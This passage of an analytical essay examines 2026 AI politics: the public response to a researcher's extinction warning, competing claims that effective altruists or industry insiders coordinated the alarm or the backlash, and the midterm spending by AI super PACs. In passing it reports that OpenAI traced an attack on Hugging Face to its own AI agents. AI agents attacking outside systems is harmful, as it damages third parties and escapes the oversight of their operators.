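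Researchers had said such things for years, but this time the response was much larger. People viewed Coxon's posts at least 173 million times. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down. The pollster David Shor found that public concern about AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. In his poll, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. But voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

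The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk. The White House shared a Defense Department post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the White House accused the movement in a memo of caring more about shrimp than families. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could sincerely misinterpret them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

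Others suspected a publicity stunt. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, and that ominous warnings often excite investors. The timing is a fair reason to suspect Anthropic, but not a good reason to suspect Coxon, who left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. He also accused the company of recklessness, which is unlikely to attract investors.

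Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares Coxon's concern, objects in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which they wouldn't do if the warnings were marketing. This does count against the crudest version of the charge. But a company might welcome warnings from its chief executive, who can promise to handle the danger responsibly, and dislike them from an employee who says the company can't.

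### Who coordinated with whom

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the fullest case that the alarm was planned. It appeared in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel. The article links Coxon's resignation with two earlier events, the attack on Hugging Face and an open letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and the article traces their leaders and donors to effective altruism.

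Some of this is real coordination. Collecting 1,300 signatures from rival companies takes organizing, and the letter acknowledged the nonprofits' help. Several of the other connections are much weaker, such as a leader's past employer or his account on an online forum. The Review also wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, leads the Future of Life Institute, which is led by Anthony Aguirre.

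The ties between these groups cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face that started the alarm, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its own agents. Redwood's funding might have affected only how Redwood interpreted the attack.

Tyler Johnston makes the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic. He argues that industry insiders promoted the attacks on people who warn about AI, and he clearly sympathises with those people. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that spread the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another connected AI safety with the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned.

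Johnston found that many of the accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen's investment firm, other industry groups or the White House. This supports his claim that people with an interest in light regulation amplified the backlash. It doesn't show that they planned it together, because a sudden rise could also happen if many people reacted to the same news. He acknowledges that some prominent critics, including a few on the left, had no known industry ties. A fairer test would apply the same method to the accounts that spread Coxon's warning and see whether they were less connected.

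Johnston's evidence is relevant to David Krueger's claim that opponents use the association with "wokeness" to dismiss fears of extinction. Coxon had warned about the end of humanity, not diversity or offensive speech, but critics still called AI safety woke.

### The same accusation from left and right

In the autumn of 2026, conservative and progressive writers made similar accusations against the AI industry. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026), a conservative column, says that alarm about AI promotes the companies' technology and helps them become a government-protected cartel. The Dossier describes an alliance between believers in AI extinction risk, most of whom it considers sincere, and companies such as Anthropic. It says the allies agree that they should be in charge, and warns that "safety" is an elastic label that could come to cover which opinions an AI model may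 express.

On the other side is Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns about the social effects of algorithms. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the American tobacco companies of the 1950s. Tobacco executives avoided regulation by demanding more research into harms that scientists had already found. He argues that AI companies talk about so many possible future risks that people overlook the evidence against their present products.

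These writers agree that companies profit from the alarm but disagree about how. The Dossier warns that it will bring too much regulation, of a kind that protects large companies. Kayser-Bril thinks it helps companies avoid regulation. The alarm could have different effects in different countries, but it can hardly have both effects on the same law. Anyone who makes the accusation therefore needs to say which rules the alarm produced or prevented, and who gained.

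The science writer Philip Ball makes a cultural version of the argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026). He says the industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of genius inventors. He thinks journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities without asking what their expertise was worth. That is a good criticism, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting the fate of humanity. But Ball also says the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. The claim in his headline that AI won't kill us is about probability, and a history of storytelling can't support it.

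Josh Marshall, who founded the liberal news site Talking Points Memo, was at first less sure. In *Inside a Perfect Storm*, published there, he noted that many observers had long seen such warnings as part of the industry's hype, but Coxon's seemed different to him. By 6 October he was asking much the same question as Johnston, but about the opposite side. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, also on the site, he pointed out that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are common among both the people who build AI and those who warn about it. He called them the "REL nexus", a shorter label similar to TESCREAL.

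The people who fund AI safety work and the people who build AI do overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Readers should know this when a group that Coefficient Giving funds assesses Anthropic or a competitor. But the overlap also has an innocent explanation, which is that people who took the idea of very powerful AI seriously early were more likely both to try to build it and to fear it.

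*The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide from the American public broadcaster NPR on Texas Public Radio's site, describes several factions and what each wants, rather than looking for someone secretly directing the dispute. It separates the "tech right", which wants to build AI as fast as possible, from a populist right that worries about jobs, children and corporate power. This distinction helps explain why conservatives are on both sides. Some of the guide's other divisions are too neat. It presents effective altruists mainly as funders and "safetyists" as researchers and campaigners, but lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists.

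### Campaigns about jobs and children

The populist right has also found allies on the left. In September, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace and a national regulator, but also wanted to cut China off from American AI. Both could take part because the event was about restricting AI, but they would struggle to agree on foreign policy.

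Some people who worry about extinction want more campaigns of this kind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the movement long feared that talking about ordinary concerns would push extinction off the agenda. It argues that worries about lost jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could instead draw the public's attention to extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says people who talk about such problems may still believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

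Public First has done something similar with child safety. An account of Public First Action's spending by AI CERTs, a certification company and not a strong source on politics, includes advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's child-safety bills. A group that campaigns on a social harm voters care about in order to elect people who will support its less popular priorities is doing what critics accuse supporters of a broad definition of doing, even if it sincerely wants both to protect children and to prevent catastrophe. Voters can judge such a campaign better if it discloses both aims.

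### The midterms and after

Neither network clearly won in November. Two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million backing Darlene Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Most other Republicans that AI super PACs supported also lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

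That reading is too generous. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, so many Republicans would have lost whatever they thought about AI, and Public First's network had supported several of the losing candidates. A California race between two Democrats is slightly better evidence. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that opposes industry-backed candidates, campaigned against Representative Jimmy Gomez, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, but the two candidates disagreed about much more than AI.

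By 1 December, the Democrats due to lead the investigation into technology companies had a long list of subjects, including surveillance, exports of Nvidia chips and the protection of children (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Representative Greg Casar was one of 37 House Democrats who asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google over its plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. Mowshowitz says that Casar had become worried about extinction after reading Yudkowsky's book on superintelligence, but the letter was about competition law and children's privacy.
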